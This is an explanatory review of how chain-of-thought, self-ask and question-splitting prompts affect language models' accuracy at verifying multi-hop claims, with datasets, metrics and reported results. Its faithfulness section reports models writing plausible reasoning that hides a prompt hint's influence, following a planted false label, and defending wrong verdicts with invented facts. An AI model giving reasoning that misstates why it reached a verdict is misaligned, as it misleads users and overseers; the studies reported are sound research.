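# Chain-of-thought, self-ask and program-guided prompting, and whether they help language models verify claims

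## Checking a claim with a language model: the task, the evidence and the scores

Chain-of-thought, self-ask and program-guided prompting all get a language model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers have tried all three on claim verification, which means deciding whether the facts support or refute a statement.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what is likely to come next. It then writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The text a user gives it to continue is called the prompt. Some prompts contain only an instruction, while others add worked examples, which the model imitates without further training. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) put twenty examples before each new claim in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*,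 and Wang and Shu (2023) used four to six in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

A direct prompt asks for only the answer. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out steps first, either by showing it worked examples or by telling it to think step by step. With self-ask, the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before answering the main question. In program-guided prompting, the model writes a short program or logical formula, and a system then carries out the steps to reach the verdict.

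### One claim, several facts

Pan and colleagues illustrate the task with the claim that James Cameron and the director of Interstellar were both born in Canada. The claim is false, because Cameron was born in Canada but Christopher Nolan, who directed Interstellar, was born in London. Checking it involves two birthplaces, and no single page is likely to give both. The claim also doesn't name Nolan, so a checker has to find out who directed the film before looking up where he was born. The program for this claim has a separate line for finding the director. A search on the claim's own words could easily return pages about Cameron and nothing useful about Nolan.

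A hop is one of the facts that a checker must combine to verify a claim. Most research on checking multi-hop claims uses five public test sets.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators made by rewriting and altering sentences from Wikipedia. Only about 12 per cent need evidence from more than one page. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is the many-hop counterpart, with 26,171 claims that each need evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. The 87,026 claims in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) are longer, and their evidence may be in table cells as well as sentences. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) has 279 scientific claims to check against 500,000 research abstracts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a question-answering dataset with about 113,000 questions, most of which need two Wikipedia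 paragraphs. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". One paragraph identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and the other gives the band, Malfunkshun.

HoVer's annotators turned HotpotQA questions and their answers into claims, then lengthened some of the claims by adding hops. In one two-hop claim, the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006. The three-hop version replaces his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", and a four-hop version also replaces the car with the model that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives. Each swap removes a name that one could have searched for. Jiang and colleagues ran a simple word-matching search and kept the top hundred pages. For supported claims, those pages included every necessary article 80 per cent of the time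 at two hops, 39 per cent at three and under 16 per cent at four.

More hops do not always mean more work, though, because one false part is enough to refute a claim. A checker who knows that Nolan was born in London can ignore Cameron altogether. But a model that wrongly places Cameron's birth in the United States also answers "refuted", and that answer is scored as correct. Wang and Shu raise this worry about direct prompts in particular.

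The correct label sometimes depends on convention. Most of these datasets have a third label, "not enough information", but they define it differently. For example, if the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence calls her a Colombian singer, the label under the FEVER guidelines is "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. Under the FEVEROUS guidelines it is "refuted", because a reader would feel misled by the claim. Jiang and colleagues found that a second annotator's label matched the majority's on only 63 of 100 claims. Agreement rose to 90 per cent when they merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, "not supported".

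### Where the evidence comes from

Pan and colleagues distinguish three settings. With gold evidence, the model receives the documents that annotators marked as settling the claim. In the open-book setting, it must first find evidence in a large collection such as Wikipedia. In the closed-book setting, it gets the claim and nothing else, and has only what it learned in training. (Some papers reserve the name "claim verification" for the gold setting. Wang and Shu include the search, and the wider sense is more useful here because the prompts appear in all three.)

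Scores vary widely between settings. Pan and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, a Google model from 2022, on the FEVEROUS claims that need only sentences as evidence. It scored 90.81 with gold evidence, 63.73 open-book and 55.16 closed-book, on a measure where guessing scores about 50. The three settings test reading a passage, finding one and recalling a fact, respectively, so a method's rank in one is a poor guide to its rank in another. On the same claims, DeBERTaV3-NLI, a model already trained on 885,242 labelled pairs of claim and evidence, scored higher than FLAN-T5 with gold evidence (91.98) but lower open-book (58.81).

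A newer model shows the same pattern. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 100 biomedical claims from SciFact, the smaller dataset that was expanded into SciFact-Open. Its accuracy was 55 per cent closed-book, 53 per cent with the results of a single search, 62 per cent when it wrote its own searches, and 86 per cent with the gold abstracts. With only 100 claims, the differences among the first three figures are within the margin of error, but the jump to 86 per cent is not. The single search used the claim itself as the query and found a gold abstract for only 4 of the 64 claims that had one.

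Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence at all. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without search results, using the same prompt. The search results raised its accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC, a set of real political and social claims, but lowered it by 24.4 points on ClimateCheck, where the claims are social-media posts and the evidence is scientific abstracts. An open-book score therefore partly measures the search engine and the collection it searches. A larger collection can also lower scores. When Wadden and colleagues checked scientific claims against 500,000 abstracts instead of about 5,000, the systems they tested lost at least 15 points of F1, a measure explained below.

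Jiang and colleagues trained a model on HoVer claims with no evidence, and it labelled 63.7 per cent correctly, where guessing would get 50. The wording of a claim evidently reveals something about its label, so closed-book scores don't measure only what a model knows. HotpotQA adds a setting between gold and open-book, in which the model gets the two gold paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones.

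### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of claims that a model labels correctly. It is easy to understand, but it can hide a complete failure on a rare label. In FEVEROUS, 56 per cent of claims are labelled "supported", 39 per cent "refuted" and about 5 per cent "not enough information". A model that never uses the third label can still reach about 95 per cent accuracy.

Macro-F1 guards against this by giving rare labels as much weight as common ones. It is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. A label's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly.

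Here is an invented test of 100 claims in the FEVEROUS proportions. Model A never answers "not enough information". Model B does, often wrongly.

| Label | Claims with it | Model A: used / correct | Model A: F1 | Model B: used / correct | Model B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 56 | 62 / 50 | 84.7 | 56 / 47 | 83.9 |
| Refuted | 39 | 38 / 30 | 77.9 | 32 / 27 | 76.1 |
| Not enough information | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 12 / 4 | 47.1 |
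| **Accuracy** | | | **80** | | **78** |
| **Macro-F1** | | | **54.2** | | **69.0** |

For model A on "supported", precision is 50 out of 62 (80.6 per cent) and recall is 50 out of 56 (89.3 per cent), so its F1 is 84.7. Model A is two points ahead on accuracy but nearly fifteen behind on macro-F1. Real systems show gaps of this size. The best one that Usmanova and colleagues tested on AVeriTeC had an accuracy of 70.9 and a macro-F1 of 48.2.

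Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so a single prediction on a rare label can change it noticeably. If model B had called one of its four correct "not enough information" claims "supported" instead, its accuracy would fall by one point and its macro-F1 by more than three. This sensitivity mostly disappears with two equally common labels, where random guessing scores about 50 on either measure. But a model that always answers "supported" then gets 50 for accuracy and 33 for macro-F1, so a macro-F1 below 50 may mean that a model favors one label, not that it is less accurate than random guessing.

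### Points and per cent

A score that rises from 58 to 66 has gained 8 percentage points, or about 14 per cent of its starting value (8 ÷ 58). Both figures are correct, but the relative gain sounds much bigger, and papers on these prompts often report it without saying that it is relative.

Pan and colleagues report a "14.9% improvement" for their program-guided method on four-hop claims with gold evidence. This is a relative gain, from a score of 58.08 to 66.75, or 8.7 points. Wang and Shu also report a relative gain, of 7.37% on three-hop claims, where their method scored 54.80 and the best rival scored 51.04, a difference of 3.8 points.

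Pan and colleagues mistakenly write that closed-book chain-of-thought prompting scored on average 2.7 points above direct prompting. Scores rose from 56.51 to 57.20, 51.75 to 53.66, 49.68 to 51.83, and 60.13 to 61.05 with chain-of-thought. The average gain is 1.4 points, about half the reported figure. The 2.7 is the average of the four relative gains, in percent.

Relative gains also look larger for methods that start from a low score. An eight-point gain is a 20 per cent improvement on a score of 40 but a 10 per cent improvement on a score of 80.

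### Two things called sampling

Researchers use "sample" for both the claims on which they test a method and the answers they draw from the model for a single claim. N can be the number of either. For example, Saqlain's N=100 means 100 claims, while Pan and colleagues' N=5 means five programs for the same claim.

A score on a few claims depends heavily on which claims are in the sample. Pan and colleagues used all 4,000 claims in HoVer's validation set, while Wang and Shu used 100 from each data set to limit costs. Testing on a subset is still common. For example, *KGCaRe* (2026) reports HotpotQA results on 500 of the 7,405 questions in the development set.

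A language model can give several answers to the same question because it assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, which Saqlain used, it picks the most likely token and gives nearly the same answer each time. Pan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, had the model write five different programs per claim, and took the majority verdict. This kind of voting is called self-consistency when the answers are chains of thought. Using five programs scored higher than using a single program in seven of the eight comparisons, but lower on open-book four-hop claims (57.74 against 59.16).

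Voting over several answers to each claim makes the verdicts steadier, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of claims. Five answers to each of 100 claims still test the method on only 100 claims. A larger test sample adds computation once, for the researcher, whereas voting adds it every time someone uses the method.

### Four views of the prompts

Supporters of chain-of-thought say a model is more accurate when it writes out its reasoning, whatever form the steps take. Supporters of self-ask want the steps to be questions, because a model or a search engine can answer each question separately. Those who favour programs and logical formulas doubt that free prose is reliable over a long chain of steps, so they want an explicit plan to direct the check. Sceptics argue that all these prompts help with mathematics and logic but do little for other tasks, including fact-checking.

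Much of the disagreement over these prompting methods is about what to compare them with. A method that searches for evidence will usually beat a direct prompt that has none, but supporters and sceptics disagree about whether the reasoning helped or only the documents did. They also disagree about whether gains on a few hundred claims from Wikipedia would hold up on a larger test or with a newer model, and whether a gain of two or three points justifies several times the computation.

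## The view that writing out the reasoning makes a model more accurate

Chain-of-thought prompting became well known in 2022, when two groups of researchers showed that large language models solve far more arithmetic problems if they write out their reasoning first. Its supporters expected it to help with other tasks too, including fact-checking, because checking a claim that combines several facts also takes several steps.

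### Worked examples or a single sentence

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of writing the examples in a prompt. The direct prompt gives each example as a question and its answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is 11. The chain-of-thought prompt adds the working, which is that 2 cans of 3 is 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the direct prompt, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

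Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted models to reason without giving them examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they ran the model again on the full text so far, plus a phrase asking for the answer in a fixed format, such as a number. This method doesn't require writing examples for each task, but it runs the model twice per question.

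### Why written steps can help

A language model takes all the text so far as input and produces each token in one pass through its layers, which are stages of calculation that run one after another. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that answers immediately has a fixed number of consecutive steps to work out the answer. If it first writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. The model can also write a longer chain for a harder problem, and so do more computation.

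Theorists have made this argument precise for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided the model's width grows slowly with the length of the input. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can't, in general, determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) fit the theory. Small transformers learned to combine long strings of symbols by fixed rules, and with written steps they got every answer right at every length. When the researchers erased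 those steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance.

These theoretical results are about problems whose number of steps keeps growing. A four-hop claim has only four steps, and a large model has dozens of layers, so the results don't show that a model must write out its reasoning to check such a claim. The argument that writing it out makes claim verification more accurate therefore depends on experiments.

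### The gains in 2022

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbol-handling tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Task | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school maths problems with several steps | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
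| SingleOp: maths problems with one step | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0 |
| CSQA: multiple-choice commonsense questions | 78.1 | 79.9 | 1.8 |
| StrategyQA: yes/no questions that need several unstated facts | 68.6 | 77.8 | 9.2 |
| Sports Understanding: is this sentence about sport plausible? | 80.5 | 95.4 | 14.9 |

(The StrategyQA score of 77.8 comes from the full results. The main text of the paper has 75.6.)

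The symbol tasks were deliberately simple. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". Writing out the reasoning raised PaLM's accuracy on two-word names from under 8 per cent to almost 100. On four-word names, longer than any in the prompt's examples, the model still got 63 per cent.

The commonsense gains did not carry over to every model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, improved from 15.6 to 46.9 on GSM8K, but fell from 79.5 to 73.5 on CSQA and slightly, from 65.9 to 65.4, on StrategyQA.

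Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% by adding only the instruction "Let's think step by step". With eight worked examples, the model scored 48.7%. The wording of the instruction mattered a lot. On another set of arithmetic problems, the model scored 17.7% with the direct prompt, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

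Kojima and colleagues' results on StrategyQA show how much a gain can depend on the baseline. With one way of asking for the final answer, the direct prompt scored 12.7 and chain-of-thought 54.8, a gain of 42 points. With another, the direct prompt scored 54.3 and chain-of-thought 52.3, a loss of 2 points. The 12.7 is far worse than guessing, so it probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than wrong answers. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the chain-of-thought instruction did not help with commonsense questions.

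Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0 to 2.4 on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues describe the chains from small models as fluent but illogical. They say a model needs around 100 billion parameters to gain, although their own 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 9.6 to 29.9. That threshold applies to the models of 2022. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), solves more maths problems with its reasoning mode on than off, but its developers trained it to reason rather than relying on prompting alone.

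### Was it the reasoning?

Chain-of-thought changes several things at once, so Wei and colleagues tried prompts that kept only part of it. In one, the model wrote just an equation before answering. In another it wrote a row of dots as long as that equation, to see whether extra tokens were enough. A third put the reasoning after the answer, in case the examples helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to the surface. These are the scores for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters:

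| Prompt | GSM8K | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.5 | 59.5 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | – |
| Dots | 6.4 | 61.6 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 63.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 14.3 | 85.8 |

None of the partial versions came close to the full chain on either task. Equations helped with simpler arithmetic, where the model could take the calculation directly from the question. The result for dots no longer holds for all models, because some recent ones gain a few points on maths problems from filler text.

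The gain also persisted when two other members of the team wrote their own chains for the same examples. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with those chains. Results varied more on a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, with accuracy ranging from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the chains.

### From arithmetic to claims

Sports Understanding is the closest of these tests to claim verification. One of its sentences is "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship." The written reasoning is that Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is American football, so the sentence isn't plausible. The model has to combine these two facts from memory. Writing out the reasoning produced a large gain in accuracy on this test for both PaLM and LaMDA.

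For the Interstellar claim, a chain of thought lets the model write "Christopher Nolan" first, so the name is already in the text when the model turns to his birthplace.

Wei and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to help most when a task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models do little better with a direct prompt. Multi-hop claims meet the first condition but may not meet the third, because larger models are better at recalling facts.

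A correct verdict on a claim is likely to be weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to an arithmetic problem. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K answers and found sound reasoning behind all but one or two. It is hard to reach the right number by accident. They warn that a model is much more likely, on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and verdicts on claims have the same problem.

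### What a reader can learn from the written steps

Supporters also value the chain of reasoning because it might show a fact-checker which fact the model got wrong, which a bare "refuted" does not. Wei and colleagues call the chain a window into the model's behaviour, but leave open how fully it accounts for the computation behind an answer.

*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, scored both the verdicts and the justifications that GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3.1 8B gave when supplied with evidence. It compared prompt styles from the fact-checking literature, using eight templates, on 350 numerical claims from the QuanTemp dataset and 150 claims from HoVer. Another language model rated how "faithful" each justification was, meaning how well it matched the evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

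Chain-of-thought did not stand out among the prompt templates. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on QuanTemp ranged from 54.9 per cent with a template that splits the claim into questions to 69.4 per cent with one that first has the model describe how the evidence relates to the claim. On HoVer, a prompt with a few examples did best for both models (65.3 and 63.3). The margin of error is about 5 points either way on 350 claims and 8 on 150, so many of the gaps between templates could be due to chance. The most minimal prompt scored slightly higher on faithfulness than the others in three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

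However, this is a weak test of chain-of-thought. Every template included a request for an explanation, so there was no direct prompt to compare with. The chain-of-thought template included an instruction to think step by step, then give the label followed by the explanation. A model that follows this format gives its verdict before its reasons, an order that barely helped LaMDA.

The thesis gives better evidence of what the faithfulness score misses. Serafeimidi added a sentence to the prompts saying that the claim "is considered" false, whether or not it was. With most templates, GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled 47 to 73 per cent of QuanTemp claims false. Some of those errors would have happened anyway. The justifications still scored about 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, within about 0.1 of their usual rating. The template that splits claims into questions was least affected by the planted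 label, possibly because it runs in two stages and the printed prompt for the second, where the model gives its verdict, omits the planted sentence.

A justification can therefore agree with the evidence, or seem to, without showing why the model chose its verdict. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" only if it does show this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the written steps. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint in the prompt or a new order of the options, then wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned that influence.

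*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested whether models check facts more accurately when they write the justification before the verdict, using 500 AVeriTeC claims with gold evidence. LLaMA 3.1 8B was right on 69.7 per cent of claims when it gave the verdict first and 72.5 per cent when it gave the justification first. Qwen3-8B scored 89.5 and 88.0 per cent, but its reasoning mode was on, so it had already reasoned before writing either part. With 500 claims, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

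The main experiments used LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. That let Devasier hold a wrong verdict constant while the model wrote the justification. In 56 per cent of cases the model defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44 per cent its justification contradicted the verdict. When Devasier gave the model these flawed justifications and asked only for a verdict, accuracy was 57.3 per cent, against 97.1 per cent with justifications written by people. So the verdict and the justification influenced each other. These results come from one unusual model, and ordinary models may behave differently.

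How much the written steps matter seems to depend on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to reason at length before answering. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start, well before another model could do so from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions that need several steps, the classifiers and the model reading the text improved at more similar rates. If claims behave like exam questions, a model may already have settled on its verdict for a simple claim from memory, so the steps it then writes reveal little about how it reached that verdict. The steps would be more likely to affect the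 verdict on a hard multi-hop claim.

Even when the steps matter, it's difficult to tell which ones do. Du and colleagues restarted a model 50 times from each point in its solution to a maths problem and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model began two steps by considering a possible mistake in the setup. One step made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far from perfectly.

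Above all, a fact-checker needs the steps to help people notice a wrong verdict. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge whether a model's answers to maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the justification. That gap is about four judgments out of 152, so the justifications had no detectable effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people reading chains of thought about moral questions spotted omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented details. In a multi-hop claim, an omission could be a hop that the model never checked.

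In tests with language models as the readers, Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for catching mistakes. Rewording the justifications or having the model express its confidence more accurately did not help. For factual questions, rewriting the justifications with the results of an outside fact-check did help.

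## The view that a claim should be broken into questions

A chain of thought can skip a fact that the verdict depends on and still end in a confident conclusion. Some researchers therefore have the model write its steps as questions, each about one fact. The case for this began with the finding that GPT-3 often answered two questions correctly but failed on a question that combined them.

### The compositionality gap

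Press and colleagues, who introduced self-ask in 2022, called this weakness the compositionality gap. Among the questions whose parts a model answers correctly, it is the share that the model still gets wrong as a whole. Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 two-hop questions to a model, and also asks each part separately. These counts are invented:

| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
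|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| At least one part wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The gap is 200 ÷ 500, or 40 per cent. The calculation excludes the bottom row because a failure there may only mean that the model lacks a fact.

Other papers calculate similar-sounding figures differently. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) divides by all the wrong answers, which here gives 200 ÷ 650, or 31 per cent. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop in accuracy from single questions to combined ones. If the model got 70 per cent of the single questions right, that drop would be 35 points, and it would include failures caused by missing facts.

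*Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. Larger models recalled more single facts, but their accuracy on questions that combined facts rose more slowly. This made changing the prompt look more promising than using a bigger model.

Newer models do better. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 100 examples of each of four tasks, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent for the largest, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation: 18 per cent for o4-mini against 49 for GPT-4o, and 31 for DeepSeek-R1 against 41 for DeepSeek-V3.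 The prompts were bare pairs, such as a title and a year, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-3.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models without allowing any written reasoning. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 34 per cent on three hops, and every model was at or near chance on four. Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, it got 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three. These are shares of all the questions, so they are not gaps in the sense above. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, and Greenblatt allows a small chance that the workaround for this failed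 and the model reasoned out of sight.

### Why known facts fail to combine

Yu and colleagues took more care than most to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of errors. They counted a question only if the model gave each fact correctly under several wordings, and then again as a separate question. Three small models recalled facts about equally reliably, at 88 to 90 per cent. But when asked to put two historical events in order, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. Qwen3's developers had rewarded it for correct answers, whereas DeepHermes-3 had learned to imitate written reasoning. The samples are tiny and the models differ in other ways, but a further experiment, which trained one model by both methods, also favoured rewarding correct answers.

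Failures rose steeply with the number of facts. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 12 per cent of the two-fact questions, 70 per cent of a group that mostly needed four, and 81 per cent of the longest. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode fixed 23 of the 32 failures that Yu and colleagues re-ran. (They also judged that 28 per cent of the failures they reviewed were problems of format or scoring, so the rates are somewhat too high.)

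Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small transformers they trained on invented facts. Their model learned to combine two facts only if the second had appeared in training as the second half of a combination. If the model had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance. The lower layers found the linking item, such as the director of a film. The upper layers then had to look up something about that item, but single facts had only trained them to output what the lower layers had already found. When the researchers ran the model's result through the same layers a second time, the model could combine the facts.

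Writing down the linking item should have a similar effect, because the model then receives its name at the first layer and only has to look up the second fact.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), small models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people. They recalled single facts with 97 per cent accuracy but got about 1 per cent of two-hop questions right. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76 per cent, but did not help with the others. Larger models show a milder version of the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts taught by extra training, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. This probably explains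 part of the gap between the near-zero scores on invented people and Gemini's 60 per cent on Nobel prizes and atomic numbers. Claims about obscure people or recent events may be more like the invented facts.

### Self-ask, step by step

Self-ask uses worked examples to teach the model a fixed pattern of questions and answers. Meng and colleagues use this HotpotQA question as an example: what government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* hold?

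1. The model writes that it needs follow-up questions.
2. It writes the first one, which asks who portrayed Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*.
3. It writes an intermediate answer, Shirley Temple.
4. It writes a second follow-up using that name, which asks what government position Shirley Temple held, and answers it: chief of protocol.
5. With nothing left to ask, it writes the final answer, chief of protocol.

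A simple question goes straight to the last step. An ordinary chain of thought might contain the same two facts without marking where one lookup ends and the next begins. With self-ask, a program can find each follow-up question, send it to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer. The model then uses that result to write its next question, so the second search can name Shirley Temple, who does not appear in the original question. *IterCOMP* (2026) describes later methods that mix such questions with searching and self-checking more freely.

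According to Plaat and colleagues, self-ask scored a few points higher than chain-of-thought on three sets of multi-hop questions. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) compared a direct prompt with one that, like self-ask, has the model write sub-questions. Both prompts were given the same retrieved text for 500 questions from each of three datasets. On HotpotQA, the sub-questions raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 67.0 to 75.6 per cent, but that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 only from 78.0 to 79.8. On the harder 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two models gained 21 and 8 points respectively. Some of the smaller model's gain there came from answering more often, since it had declined 46 per cent of the questions with the direct prompt.

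Meng and colleagues tested how much good sub-questions help a model. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the two documents needed to answer each question, sometimes in different languages, and selected the cases where it answered both parts correctly but the whole question wrongly. Giving it the right sub-questions one at a time raised its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 7.16 to 39.77 on these cases. Telling it to think step by step helped less. But the sub-questions came with the dataset, whereas self-ask has to write its own, so this gain is an upper bound for self-ask. Because the model had just failed these cases, any new prompt would also be likely to improve the score somewhat.

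To check a claim, the model asks questions about each part of the statement instead of working towards an answer. When Wang and Shu tested self-ask on claims, it beat the direct prompt in four of seven tests. Their version used the same sub-questions and Google answers as their chain-of-thought baseline, and differed only in showing the model the questions again when it gave its verdict.

### HiSS: splitting a news claim twice

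Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, designed a question-based prompt specifically for claims after finding that chain-of-thought did worse than a direct prompt on real news claims. They identified two reasons. The model's reasoning left out parts of a claim, and the model made up facts it lacked. Both happened with the claim that Donald Trump said he loves war, "including with nukes". The reasoning never dealt with the nuclear weapons, and it cited invented speeches in which Trump, as president, proclaimed a love of war. Trump made the remark about loving war "in a certain way" in a 2015 campaign speech, and the one about nuclear weapons in a separate interview about Japan.

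Their method, hierarchical step-by-step prompting or HiSS, uses four worked examples and one long, interrupted piece of writing by the model:

1. The model splits the claim into sub-claims. The examples show it how far to go. One, about a crayon maker who was colour-blind, has four sub-claims, and another stays whole.
2. For the first sub-claim, the model writes a question. The program pauses it and asks whether it is confident of the answer.
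3. If the model writes "yes", it answers from memory. If it writes "no", the program sends the question to Google and inserts the top result, leaving out pages whose addresses mark them as fact-checks.
4. The model writes further questions, which can depend on the earlier answers, until it has none left. It then moves on to the next sub-claim.
5. After the last sub-claim, it chooses a label for the whole claim.

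Splitting a claim into questions is meant to prevent omissions, and searching is meant to prevent invented facts. One test claim says that 57 per cent of US federal spending goes to the military and just 1 per cent to food and agriculture. Direct prompting and chain-of-thought both labelled it true, and chain-of-thought repeated the two percentages as if they were budget figures. With HiSS, the model generated a question about each percentage. It was confident that defence took about a sixth of spending but not confident about food, and the search result put nutrition programmes at about 5 per cent. It correctly labelled the claim false.

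Zhang and Gao used GPT-3.5 on two sets of real claims. RAWFC, based on the fact-checking site Snopes, has 200 test claims and three possible labels. LIAR, based on PolitiFact, has 1,251 test claims and six possible labels, from "true" to "pants-fire". ReAct, in the table, is a prompt that alternates reasoning with searches the model chooses.

| Method | RAWFC (F1) | LIAR (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 48.5 | 27.0 |
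| Chain-of-thought | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| Chain-of-thought, after searching for the claim itself | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| ReAct | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | 53.9 | 37.5 |

HiSS also beat the best earlier system trained on such claims, which scored 52.0 and 29.5. But its lead over the direct prompt on RAWFC could plausibly be due to chance. The three labels there are almost equally common, so average recall is close to accuracy, and by that estimate HiSS labelled about 109 of the 200 claims correctly, against 97 for the direct prompt.

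The LIAR test is much larger, but the F1 there may overstate how well HiSS did. Zhang and Gao calculated it from average precision and average recall instead of averaging the F1 of each label. This never gives a lower figure than ordinary macro-F1, and gives a higher one when precision and recall are far apart, as they are for HiSS on LIAR (46.8 and 31.3). HiSS led the direct prompt by 10.5 points on F1 but by 6 on recall.

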